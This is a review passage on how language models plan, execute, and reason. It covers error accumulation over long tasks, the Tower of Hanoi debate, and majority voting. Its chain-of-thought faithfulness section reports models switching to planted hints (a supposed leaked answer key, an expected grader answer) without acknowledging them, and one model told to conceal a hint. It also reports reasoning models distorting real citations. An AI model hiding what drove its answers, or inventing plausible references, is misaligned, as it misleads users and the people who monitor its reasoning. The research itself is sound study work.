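In 2023 Arora and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4 often sketched a sensible solution and then made mistakes carrying it out. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*. They divide problem solving into planning, executing and verifying, and tested the first two on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. GPT-4.1-mini condensed each problem's reference solution into a list of key steps, usually three or four, and judged whether the model's solution contained them all. When a solution did, GPT-4.1-mini also judged whether the model had carried out the steps correctly.

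Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems, but how well a model executed its plan depended heavily on its size. Reinforcement learning improved execution much more than planning. It helped the model more consistently solve problems it could already sometimes solve, but the model still solved none of the test problems on which all 64 earlier attempts had failed. Execution could also depend on wording that made no difference to the mathematics. In one problem, the 1.5-billion-weight model's chance of success depended heavily on whether it had written "unit" or "block".

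In this study, "execution" includes the mathematical knowledge a step needs as well as algebra and arithmetic, so claiming that a triangle has six sides counts as bad execution. Under this report's definitions, it is a recall error. Reinforcement learning reduced elementary mistakes and basic logical errors but had little effect on false statements about high-school mathematics. The finding therefore supports the idea that models know roughly what to do before they can do it reliably, but it doesn't show that their remaining errors are mostly slips.

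Planning is also easy when a textbook problem has one standard solution of three or four steps. Qin and colleagues expect planning to be much harder in advanced competitions, and most failures on Bartosz Naskręcki's research-level problem did come from missing ideas.

### Addition with the plan and the facts supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs neither planning nor recall. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If "apple" is 14 and "chair" is −30, the totals after these two words are 14 and −16.

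The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The models made almost no mistakes when they only had to look up words or only had to add pairs of numbers, but they had trouble when they also had to keep track of the total.

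Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant p. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, so an old mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained errors. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers.

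With 100 turns of correct history, models with more than 200 billion weights stayed almost perfect, so length was mostly a problem for smaller ones. But when Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the history, all these models did worse, and their accuracy fell further as more errors were planted. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

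Reasoning models mostly avoided the problem. The Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode did just as well at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or it may have helped that the software deletes the chain of thought from earlier turns, so each turn starts afresh. Deleting old turns helped the other models too, but it works only because the last total contains everything the next turn needs. Telling models to recheck earlier totals gave mixed results, and the reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

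Finally, the researchers measured how many numbers a model could add in one go while getting the sum right at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one uncorrected error in about 10,000 steps and Gemini's to one in about 540. GPT-5 could therefore add about 18 times as many numbers as Gemini with a per-step accuracy of 99.99 per cent, compared with Gemini's 99.81 per cent.

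### The argument over the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time and never onto a smaller disk. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but almost never with eight or more, which takes at least 255.

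Shojaee and colleagues then wrote the complete solution method into the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. They still failed at about the same number of disks. A second puzzle, which involves swapping two rows of checkers, gave the same result.

A constant error rate per move cannot explain such a steep fall. If "almost always" means a 95 per cent success rate on 31 moves, the formula gives about 66 per cent on 255 moves (0.95 to the power 255/31). Either the models made more errors per move on larger puzzles, or something other than random slips stopped them.

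Lawsen (2025) argues in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, that the obstacle was the length of the answer. Models had sometimes written that they would stop to avoid making the list too long. Several models were very accurate when asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. Lawsen also points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, and a boat that holds three cannot take six or more pairs across.

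In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main result does not depend on those puzzles. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. If the lists had only stopped early, the moves in them would have been correct.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time continuing from the position it had reached, so that output length mattered much less. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, often moving disks back and forth indefinitely with legal moves. But Gemini reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four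 or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the steps are alike.

Lawsen's programs show that the models knew the method for the Tower of Hanoi. The models had trouble carrying it out by hand, which a model that can run code doesn't need to do.

### A million steps without an error

Five months after the Apple study, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported a correct solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, and called it separately for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return one move and the resulting position. A program passed that position to the next call.

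For each move, the program collected answers until one led every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and its wrong answers all agree, the vote is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.999 and a move is chosen once it leads by k = 3 votes, the wrong move is chosen about once in a billion moves, and the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is 99.9 per cent. Without voting, that chance is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

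Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and estimated beforehand that the model made about one error per thousand moves. They discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because answers above about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Discarding these answers mattered mainly for correlated errors, since without it the first two answers to the same move were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. Even in the successful run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

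In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, by contrast, voting helped only a little. One likely reason is that all the votes in a turn were based on the same conversation, including its earlier errors, whereas Meyerson and colleagues gave each call only the current position. *LEAD* (2026) compared separating the steps with only shortening the context, and attributed most of the gain in reliability to the separation.

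Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so their result concerns only execution. Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step, which isn't the case when a model has learned a false theorem. Their program counted votes by exact match, which works for "move disk 3 to peg 2", but two correct proofs of a lemma will rarely agree word for word. The researchers describe an extension in which models also propose ways to split a task and vote on them, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They say it is still an open question whether important problems can generally be split into such small steps.

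### A bound on reasoning without new input

Splitting a task creates a risk of its own, because anything that one step leaves out is lost to the next. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, states a mathematical bound on this loss. Let E be the evidence a model receives and Oₜ the text after round t of reasoning. The mutual information I(E; Oₜ) measures how much reading Oₜ reduces one's uncertainty about E. Shin's theorem says that, on average,

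I(E; Oₜ₊₁) ≤ I(E; Oₜ).

This follows from a standard result called the data processing inequality. A photocopy of a photocopy can't restore a detail that the first copy lost. Shin gives four conditions:

- The same model, with the same weights, performs every round.
- The evidence appears only once, at the start.
- Each round depends only on the output of the previous round and the model's weights.
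- If several copies of the model take part, the procedure combines their outputs symmetrically.

Shin had copies of a model debate whether supplied evidence supports a claim. In one version, the accuracy of the final verdicts fell by 12 per cent, while a score for how well the evidence supported the written reasoning fell by 43 per cent. Letting the model consult the evidence again in each round restored that score to 98 per cent of its original level.

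The inequality is sound, but it implies less than Shin suggests. It rules out any increase in information about the evidence, but allows that information to stay the same indefinitely. It also does not determine whether an answer is correct. In the stick problem from JEE Advanced, the task is to find the ratio h/l, even though the ratio adds no information to the problem and the laws of mechanics. Deduction makes consequences explicit without adding information in this sense, so a long, valid proof satisfies the inequality.

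The theorem also does not apply directly to the support score in the experiments, because a text that negated every sentence of the evidence would carry just as much information about the evidence but score close to zero.

Shin conjectures that the bound extends to a single model's chain of thought and argues that longer reasoning makes the problem worse, but does not test this. An ordinary chain of thought does not meet the theorem's third condition, because the model computes each new token from all the text so far, including the original problem and any documents. The model can therefore return to the evidence at any point. It may still neglect that evidence, as the models in CL-bench often did, but this neglect does not follow from the theorem.

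The bound does apply when the model has only a summary of the original text, as in the memory systems that Garg and colleagues tested. Further reasoning about the summary cannot restore a condition it omits, though the model might still recall the condition from its weights. The practical remedy is to show the model the source again, as Shin's experiment did. Meyerson and colleagues' chain of separate calls avoided the loss because a position in the Tower of Hanoi contains everything that later moves require, and the program repeated the strategy in every call.

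### Long tasks in late 2026

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents, still treats it as an open question whether reliability on such tasks improves with scale at all. Recent measurements, mostly of agents that work at a computer, show large differences between models.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides tasks in a computer terminal into successive segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88 per cent of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74 per cent. Only 47 per cent of Claude's runs and 16 per cent of GLM's passed all six segments. Because the averages are geometric means of the pass rates at each segment, these shares must equal 0.88⁶ and 0.74⁶, apart from rounding. The match therefore does not show that errors are independent or that the error rate stays constant.

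Many failed runs complete much of the task. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which gives credit for partial progress on tasks of up to three hours, several mid-ranking models had average scores 0.2 to 0.5 higher than the share of tasks they finished. The number of steps also varies between models. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra's solutions took a median of 37 steps, while those of the older GPT-5.6 Sol took 67. A model that finds a shorter solution has fewer chances to make a mistake, even if it is no more accurate at each step.

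*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score for scenes with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score for short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's program for coding agents, so the drop depends partly on the software around the model.

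## Experiments that alter the written reasoning

Correcting a model's written steps improves its answer only if the answer depends on those steps. In the earlier example, the model says rod A conducts electricity because the user guessed so. A step checker could change "Rod A is silver" to "Rod A is copper", and the reasoning would then match the sheet, but the answer would still come from the guess. If the guess were wrong, the correction would only make a wrong answer look better supported. Proofs are partly an exception, because the reader wants the written argument itself. But a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before the proof, and the proof might not depend on it.

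Researchers test this mainly by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, or by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the first design in 2023. They added cues to questions, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them in their chains of thought. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

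Young then tested 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. When a model switched to that option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. If it did not, the case counted as unfaithful. The results for the five hints that added text to the question were:

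| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this option by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

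The average was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size had little to do with its rate.

Chance may explain part of the low rate for the first hint, because a model that switches to the hinted option by chance has no influence to acknowledge. Each hint appeared in 5,976 runs. If an unsure model would have switched to the hinted option anyway in 4 per cent of them, such switches would make up more than a third of the cases for the first hint but only 7 per cent for the last.

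The percentages also depend on the wording of the hints, the judge and which part of the output is checked. Young measured 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard or an updated model could explain the difference. The rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent under a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final responses, so a user who sees only the response would usually not see the hint mentioned.

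*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might prompt a model to look for an argument for option C, which might then lead it to answer C. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly argues that a chain of thought can be necessary for the answer, meaning that changing it changes the answer, and still omit something in the prompt that mattered. Low acknowledgment rates are therefore good evidence that written reasoning is incomplete, but weak evidence that correcting it would have no effect.

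### Edited steps

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly how the written steps affect the answer, using an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights. In one problem, 30 per cent of "Huhulians" own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so the correct answer is that 7.2 per cent of all Huhulians own at least four. The researchers changed 24 to 20 in the model's reasoning and had it continue. It calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent.

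The researchers also cut chains of thought short and asked the model to answer immediately. On three sets of school science questions, the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time, but on algebra word problems it changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time. Rewording the steps made little difference to accuracy, so the phrasing probably did not contain hidden useful information. Replacing the steps with dots gave no benefit, although filler text does help some recent models recall facts.

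An answer can also depend on steps that do not improve it. The model's answers depended on its chain of thought more for a set of logic questions than for any other set except algebra, yet the chain of thought raised its accuracy on the logic questions only from 42 to 43 per cent.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) applied a stricter test to 12 open reasoning models. Its benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's chain of thought, as if that model had written it, and let the model continue. They scored only cases where the argument contradicted the model's original position.

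Suppose a model originally argues for A and answers A, and the inserted argument favours B. The definition treats the possible outcomes as follows:

| What the model writes next | Counts as |
|---|---|
| It argues for B and answers B | Faithful |
| It argues for B but answers A without explaining why | Unfaithful |
| It argues for A without mentioning the flaw and answers A | Unfaithful |
| It points out the flaw, argues for A and answers A | Unfaithful, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed position |

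By this standard, 49.7 per cent of cases were unfaithful. The share of faithful cases was 73.3 per cent for Qwen3-32B, but 27.5 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B and 26.1 per cent for Magistral-Small. By subject, the share was 70.2 per cent on legal questions, 28.1 per cent on mathematics and 24.2 per cent on code. Han and colleagues think the share is low on mathematics because an error must be corrected before the solution can continue, and models often correct it silently.

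The definition makes these figures hard to use as a measure of reliability. If A is the right answer, the last two rows of the table describe a model that recovers from a bad argument, which most users would want. A score of 49.7 per cent therefore doesn't mean that half of all answers are independent of the written steps.

Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. In models already trained on worked examples, adding reinforcement learning lowered the faithful share from 60.1 to 46.3 per cent for MiMo-7B and from 61.4 to 50.9 per cent for Olmo-3-7B. They suspect the cause is rewards that depend on the format and the final answer, similar to those used to train Aryabhata 2. But a version of MiMo trained only with reinforcement learning scored 58.7 per cent, close to the base model's 59.3, so such rewards do not always have this effect.

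Tests that edit reasoning steps can exaggerate how much the reasoning affects the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave small models complete solutions to school word problems, many ending in a line such as "The answer is 24". Putting errors in the last third of the solution lowered one model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first deleted just the answer line, similar errors lowered it by 4 points, which suggests the model had mostly been copying that line. The largest model tested, with 32 billion weights, rarely did this. Lanham and colleagues' test with inserted mistakes is less prone to this problem because the model had to write the rest of the solution itself.

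The tests can also miss steps that matter. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that if a model reaches its answer by two routes, removing a step from one of them may leave the answer unchanged, even though the model used both. It still found that the steps of OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary in 74 to 88 per cent of cases on five of six tasks.

### How a model learns to skip its own steps

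To see how such behaviour could arise, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small models from scratch on two million short calculations. Each has a problem, one intermediate step and an answer, and all numbers wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The researchers define faithfulness in two ways. Under the consistency-based definition, a model is faithful if it writes the correct step and the correct answer, but this doesn't show that the answer came from the step. The intervention-based definition requires changing the step, for instance to 30 − 19. A model that uses the written step then answers 11, while one that ignores it works from the original problem and still answers 96.

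Wang and colleagues then corrupted some of the training examples by replacing a number in the problem or the first number in the step, while keeping the original answer. If 1 per cent of problems and 10 per cent of steps are corrupted, a model can be right about 99 per cent of the time by using the problem and skipping the step, but only about 90 per cent of the time by relying on the step.

The models did learn to skip in that setting, but only after long training. They first reasoned step by step, then entered a mixed stage in which they spread their probability almost evenly over all 97 possible answers when the problem and the step conflicted. Wang and colleagues interpret this uncertainty as a simple form of self-checking. The models stayed in the mixed stage when 10 per cent of both problems and steps were corrupted, and kept reasoning step by step when 10 per cent of problems but only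 1 per cent of steps were corrupted.

When no steps are corrupted, a model can answer perfectly either by working from the written step or by skipping it and working from the problem, but the models still reasoned step by step. The researchers attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since working from the step takes one operation and skipping it takes two. When they lengthened the problems so that skipping took three operations, the models tolerated more corrupted steps before they began to skip.

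They also report that shortcuts encourage skipping, but the evidence for this is weaker. Some of their shortcut problems end in multiplication by zero, so altering the step would leave the answer at zero even if the model followed every step. The experiments also cover only training by prediction, and reinforcement learning may have different effects on large models.

### Correctness and uncertainty

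A model can faithfully follow its steps to a wrong answer, as happened in the failed attempts at Martin Hairer's question if the false equivalence really did produce the conclusion. A model can also reach a correct answer through bad steps, and many chains of thought in GRACE did so by making unsupported claims. Han and colleagues found no significant relationship between accuracy and their measure of faithfulness after accounting for differences between models and tasks.

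Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, reached a similar result with a different measure. They had a language model identify which earlier steps each step logically needs. They then measured how much the tested model's token probabilities depended on those steps, D₂, and how much more they depended on the rest of the earlier reasoning, D₁. Unfaithfulness is the share of the total that the needed steps do not explain:

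unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

If an answer logically needs only steps 3 and 5, but removing step 2 also shifts the model's probabilities for it, that shift adds to D₁. As a check, the researchers told a model that an expert favoured a certain answer and that it must not mention this. The unfaithfulness of its final answers on the MATH problems rose from 3.1 to 5.0 per cent.

Liu and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 30 billion weights on three sets of problems and found no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. On two sets of mathematics problems, the largest model's reasoning was slightly more faithful when its answer was wrong than when it was right, but the reverse was true on questions that combine facts from Wikipedia.

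Answers were consistently more unfaithful when the model was more uncertain about them, as measured by how widely it spread its probability over possible tokens. The rank correlation was between 0.33 and 0.80, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Unfaithfulness over the whole chain of thought showed no clear link with this uncertainty. Part of the link for answers may come from how unfaithfulness was measured, because when the needed steps already make an answer nearly certain, the other steps can barely change its probability.

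Liu and colleagues also deleted every step that did not lead logically to the answer and had the models answer again. In eight of ten combinations of model and problem set, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point. Correcting an error in one of those steps would probably also have made little difference to accuracy.

### Whether steps matter more on hard problems

One reply to the evidence of unfaithful reasoning is that a model depends little on its written steps for problems it can solve without them, but does depend on them for harder problems. Lanham and colleagues already found some support for this in 2023. On seven of their eight sets of questions, a chain of thought changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of a model with 175 billion. The models also depended less on their steps for easier addition problems.

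Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the idea by changing one step of a correct solution, deleting everything after it and having the model continue. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model ended on a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy in brackets:

| Model | School word problems | Academic questions | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
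| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

Gemma and Llama were much more likely to follow an error on the sets they found harder. The kinds of edit differed between sets, and some edits to the academic questions and puzzles simply asserted a wrong option, so suggestibility could explain part of the increase. In a cleaner comparison, limited to altered numbers, Gemma followed the error 3.9 per cent of the time in school word problems and 64.5 per cent of the time in harder arithmetic. The automatic labels also overstated the rate for the puzzles. Human annotators who checked a random sample put it at 24 per cent instead of 44, which was still higher than for the other two sets.

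The DeepSeek model followed few of the inserted errors, even on puzzles it usually got wrong. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking its work that it learned in reasoning training. But they edited the steps it writes after its long chain of thought, when it may already have worked out the answer.

These results are fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a model's reasoning, since the steps seem to matter most where the model most needs help. However, Jia and Mu only put errors into correct solutions. A model that follows a false step may not make good use of a true one, especially if it cannot finish the problem.

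Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a small program called a probe to predict each model's final answer from its internal numbers partway through the chain of thought. They also interrupted the models to make them answer immediately, and had another model look for an answer in the text so far. On fairly easy academic questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early on, long before the text revealed an answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually. The gap between the text and the internal signals nearly disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 but only narrowed for GPT-OSS-120B.

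*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that being able to read an answer from a model's internal numbers doesn't mean the model has settled on it. The forced answers are stronger evidence, because the model gives them itself. Boppana and colleagues also stopped the models once the probe's confidence was high, which saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on the easier questions and 30 per cent on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

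The timing of a correction may matter as well as its content. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that a reasoning model usually settles on its answer after a single pivotal step, and that its later hedging and rechecking barely change the answer's probability. In Jia and Mu's experiments, models followed 33.5 per cent of errors inserted a quarter of the way through a solution but 22.5 per cent of those inserted three quarters of the way through, partly because fewer steps remained for the error to affect. A step checker that reads only the finished chain of thought would have to make the model redo everything after the faulty step.

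## Restricting what the model can write

Developers can try to keep a model from writing unsupported steps, rather than correct them afterward. The loosest method is to tell the model which facts it may use. Stricter methods raise the probability of tokens that fit the supplied text, block tokens that would take the output outside a permitted set, or split the reasoning into separate calls that each include only certain facts.

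### Telling the model which facts to use

An instruction is only more text in the model's input, so it makes some outputs less likely but doesn't rule any out. In Pham and colleagues' tests, a model told to add no outside information still added a fact about Bromma from memory.

Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, tested what happens when an instruction is hard to obey. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had to list ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, such as diffusion models and federated learning. Researchers in this field publish most of their famous papers at conferences or as preprints, which the instruction ruled out. The models had no search tool. They also had to fill in every field, down to the page numbers, and add no explanation, so they could not answer that they didn't know. Each model did the task once with reasoning and once with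 its reasoning off or at the lowest setting. Twenty students then looked up the references, 250 for each condition. The results in per cent were:

| | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, reasoning on | Gemini, lowest reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not from a journal | 74.8 | 13.2 | 66.0 | 26.0 |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
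| Invented paper | 8.0 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| None of these errors | 12.4 | 65.2 | 21.2 | 49.2 |

When the models reasoned, they broke the rule much less often but altered the details of real papers about twice as often. In one case, a model gave the right authors, title and year for a paper from the NeurIPS conference, but placed it in an IEEE journal with a made-up volume and page numbers. Such an error is harder to catch than a reference to an invented paper, because a reader who searches for the title will find a real paper.

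Niimi concludes that reasoning models trade honest violations for distortions. The trade looks better than that in the last row of the table, which shows what remains after subtracting the three kinds of error. GPT-5.2's violations fell by 61.6 points, while its altered and invented papers together rose by only 8.8. Most of the difference apparently consists of real journal articles, so the demand was hard but possible to meet. Still, the share of altered or invented references rose from 12.8 per cent for both models to 21.6 for GPT-5.2 and 24.8 for Gemini. It is also uncertain whether the models had learned the facts they altered. Niimi uses the papers' citation counts to infer that the models had, and did not examine their reasoning.

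A model that has to cite a supplied passage for every claim could similarly cite one that doesn't quite support the claim. Niimi recommends giving models an acceptable alternative, such as permission to answer "I don't know".

### Giving the supplied text more weight

Context-aware decoding changes the next-token probabilities directly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each token, once with the document in its input and once without. Each run gives every possible token a score, which the software would normally convert into a probability. The method combines the two scores:

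new score = (1 + α) · score with the document − α · score without it

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and at α = 0 the model writes as usual. In terms of probabilities, each token gets the weight

(probability with the document)^(1+α) / (probability without it)^α,

and dividing by the sum of all the weights gives the new probabilities. The method therefore favours tokens that the document made more likely.

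In Shi and colleagues' example, the document states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the user asks how many times it has won. Meta's LLaMA model still answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date. Suppose that "Two" and "Three" are the only possible tokens, that their probabilities are as follows, and that α = 1:

| Token | Without the document | With the document | Weight | New probability |
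|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Three | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 | 0.8 |

The document alone was not enough to change the most likely answer, but the adjustment was.

The formula doesn't test whether the document supports a token. If the document also raised the probability of "1978" from 0.001 to 0.04, that token's weight would be 0.04² / 0.001 = 1.6, the same as for "Three", even though "1978" makes no sense as an answer. Context-aware decoding therefore makes some outputs more likely without guaranteeing anything about them.

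In 2023, Shi and colleagues tested models on documents in which they had replaced the correct name with a wrong one. LLaMA with 30 billion weights gave the document's answer 9.6 per cent of the time without the adjustment and 37.7 per cent with it. For the larger FLAN-T5 model, which Google had trained to follow instructions, the rate rose only from 73.0 to 77.1 per cent, and on unaltered documents it fell from 85.5 to 82.5 per cent. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because recent models already accept most plain statements in their input, as Jeripity Venkata found, which leaves less room for improvement.

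*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out that the second run also doubles the computation. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposes a new version of the idea and cites others that adapt the adjustment to the degree of conflict or are designed to avoid making good answers worse.

### Blocking everything outside a permitted set

Constrained decoding sets the probability of some tokens to zero. Before each token, a program works out which continuations could still lead to a permitted output and blocks the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the rule as follows, in slightly different notation:

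P_C(token | text so far) = P(token | text so far) / Z if the token is allowed, and 0 if it is not,

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to all the allowed tokens. Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

Developers mostly use this to make a model write valid code or fill in a form correctly. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, used it to hold a model to facts. Their facts come from a knowledge graph, a database in which each entry links two things by a relation. Suppose a small graph contains five facts:

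- Nikola Tesla → born in → Smiljan
- Smiljan → located in → Croatia
- Nikola Tesla → died in → New York City
- New York City → located in → United States
- Thomas Edison → born in → Milan, Ohio

A user asks in which present-day country Tesla was born. The program lists every path of one or two facts that starts from Tesla's name, which leaves out the fact about Edison. It stores the paths in a prefix tree, a structure that shows which tokens can follow each beginning.

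This example treats each name and relation as one token. Suppose that after "Nikola Tesla" the model gives "invented" a probability of 0.5, "born in" 0.3 and "died in" 0.2. No path continues with "invented", so the program blocks it. Z is then 0.5, and dividing by Z raises "born in" to 0.6 and "died in" to 0.4. If the model writes "born in", it might then give "Belgrade" a probability of 0.8 and "Smiljan" 0.2. The program blocks "Belgrade", which would have been a recall error, so the model has to write "Smiljan", and the path can continue to Croatia.

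But the model chooses "died in" in 40 per cent of attempts, and then writes:

Nikola Tesla → died in → New York City → located in → United States

Both facts are true and in the graph, but they don't answer the question. The constraint guarantees only that every fact in the path belongs to the permitted set. If the graph wrongly listed Tesla's birthplace as Belgrade, the constraint would force the model to write "Belgrade" even if it would otherwise have correctly written "Smiljan".

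### What graph constraints achieved

Luo and colleagues trained a small model to choose paths in Freebase, a large collaborative database. For each question, the small model produces ten paths, each followed by a tentative answer. A general model such as ChatGPT reads all ten and writes the final answer. The constraint applies only to the paths, so either model can still write an answer that the paths do not support.

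With the constraint on, every path for the more complex of two sets of questions was in the graph. With it off, only 48.1 per cent of the correctly answered questions had a path in the graph, yet the share of correct answers barely changed. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) concludes that answer accuracy and staying within the graph are different properties. In one unconstrained run, the model was asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell was from. It wrote a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa, but then correctly answered Mobile, Alabama. On the simpler set, removing the constraint also made the answers less accurate.

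Choosing relevant paths depended on training. On the simpler questions, the system found a correct answer 28.3 per cent of the time when the paths were chosen by a Llama model with 8 billion weights that had not been trained for the task. ChatGPT without a graph scored 59.3 per cent, so true but irrelevant facts apparently gave worse results than no facts. After the Llama model was trained on paths that led to correct answers, the system reached 92.7 per cent, though it probably helped that the training questions came from the same collections as the test questions. On 100 medical questions with an unfamiliar medical graph, the system scored 66 per cent, against 64 for ChatGPT alone.

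The failures that Luo and colleagues describe resemble the Tesla example. Asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, the system followed a valid path about her government office and answered "Queensland" instead of South Brisbane. Asked who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street*, it answered "Ken Barlow", because the graph did not contain the actor's name. Like Niimi's instruction, a constraint that always requires some path leaves the model no way to report that the fact is missing.

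A model can also draw a conclusion that does not follow from a relevant path. In an example path from Luo and colleagues, Alice is married to Bob and Bob is the father of Charlie, from which one could infer that Alice is Charlie's mother. But she could be his stepmother. The constraint does not check this inference, because the path contains only those two facts.

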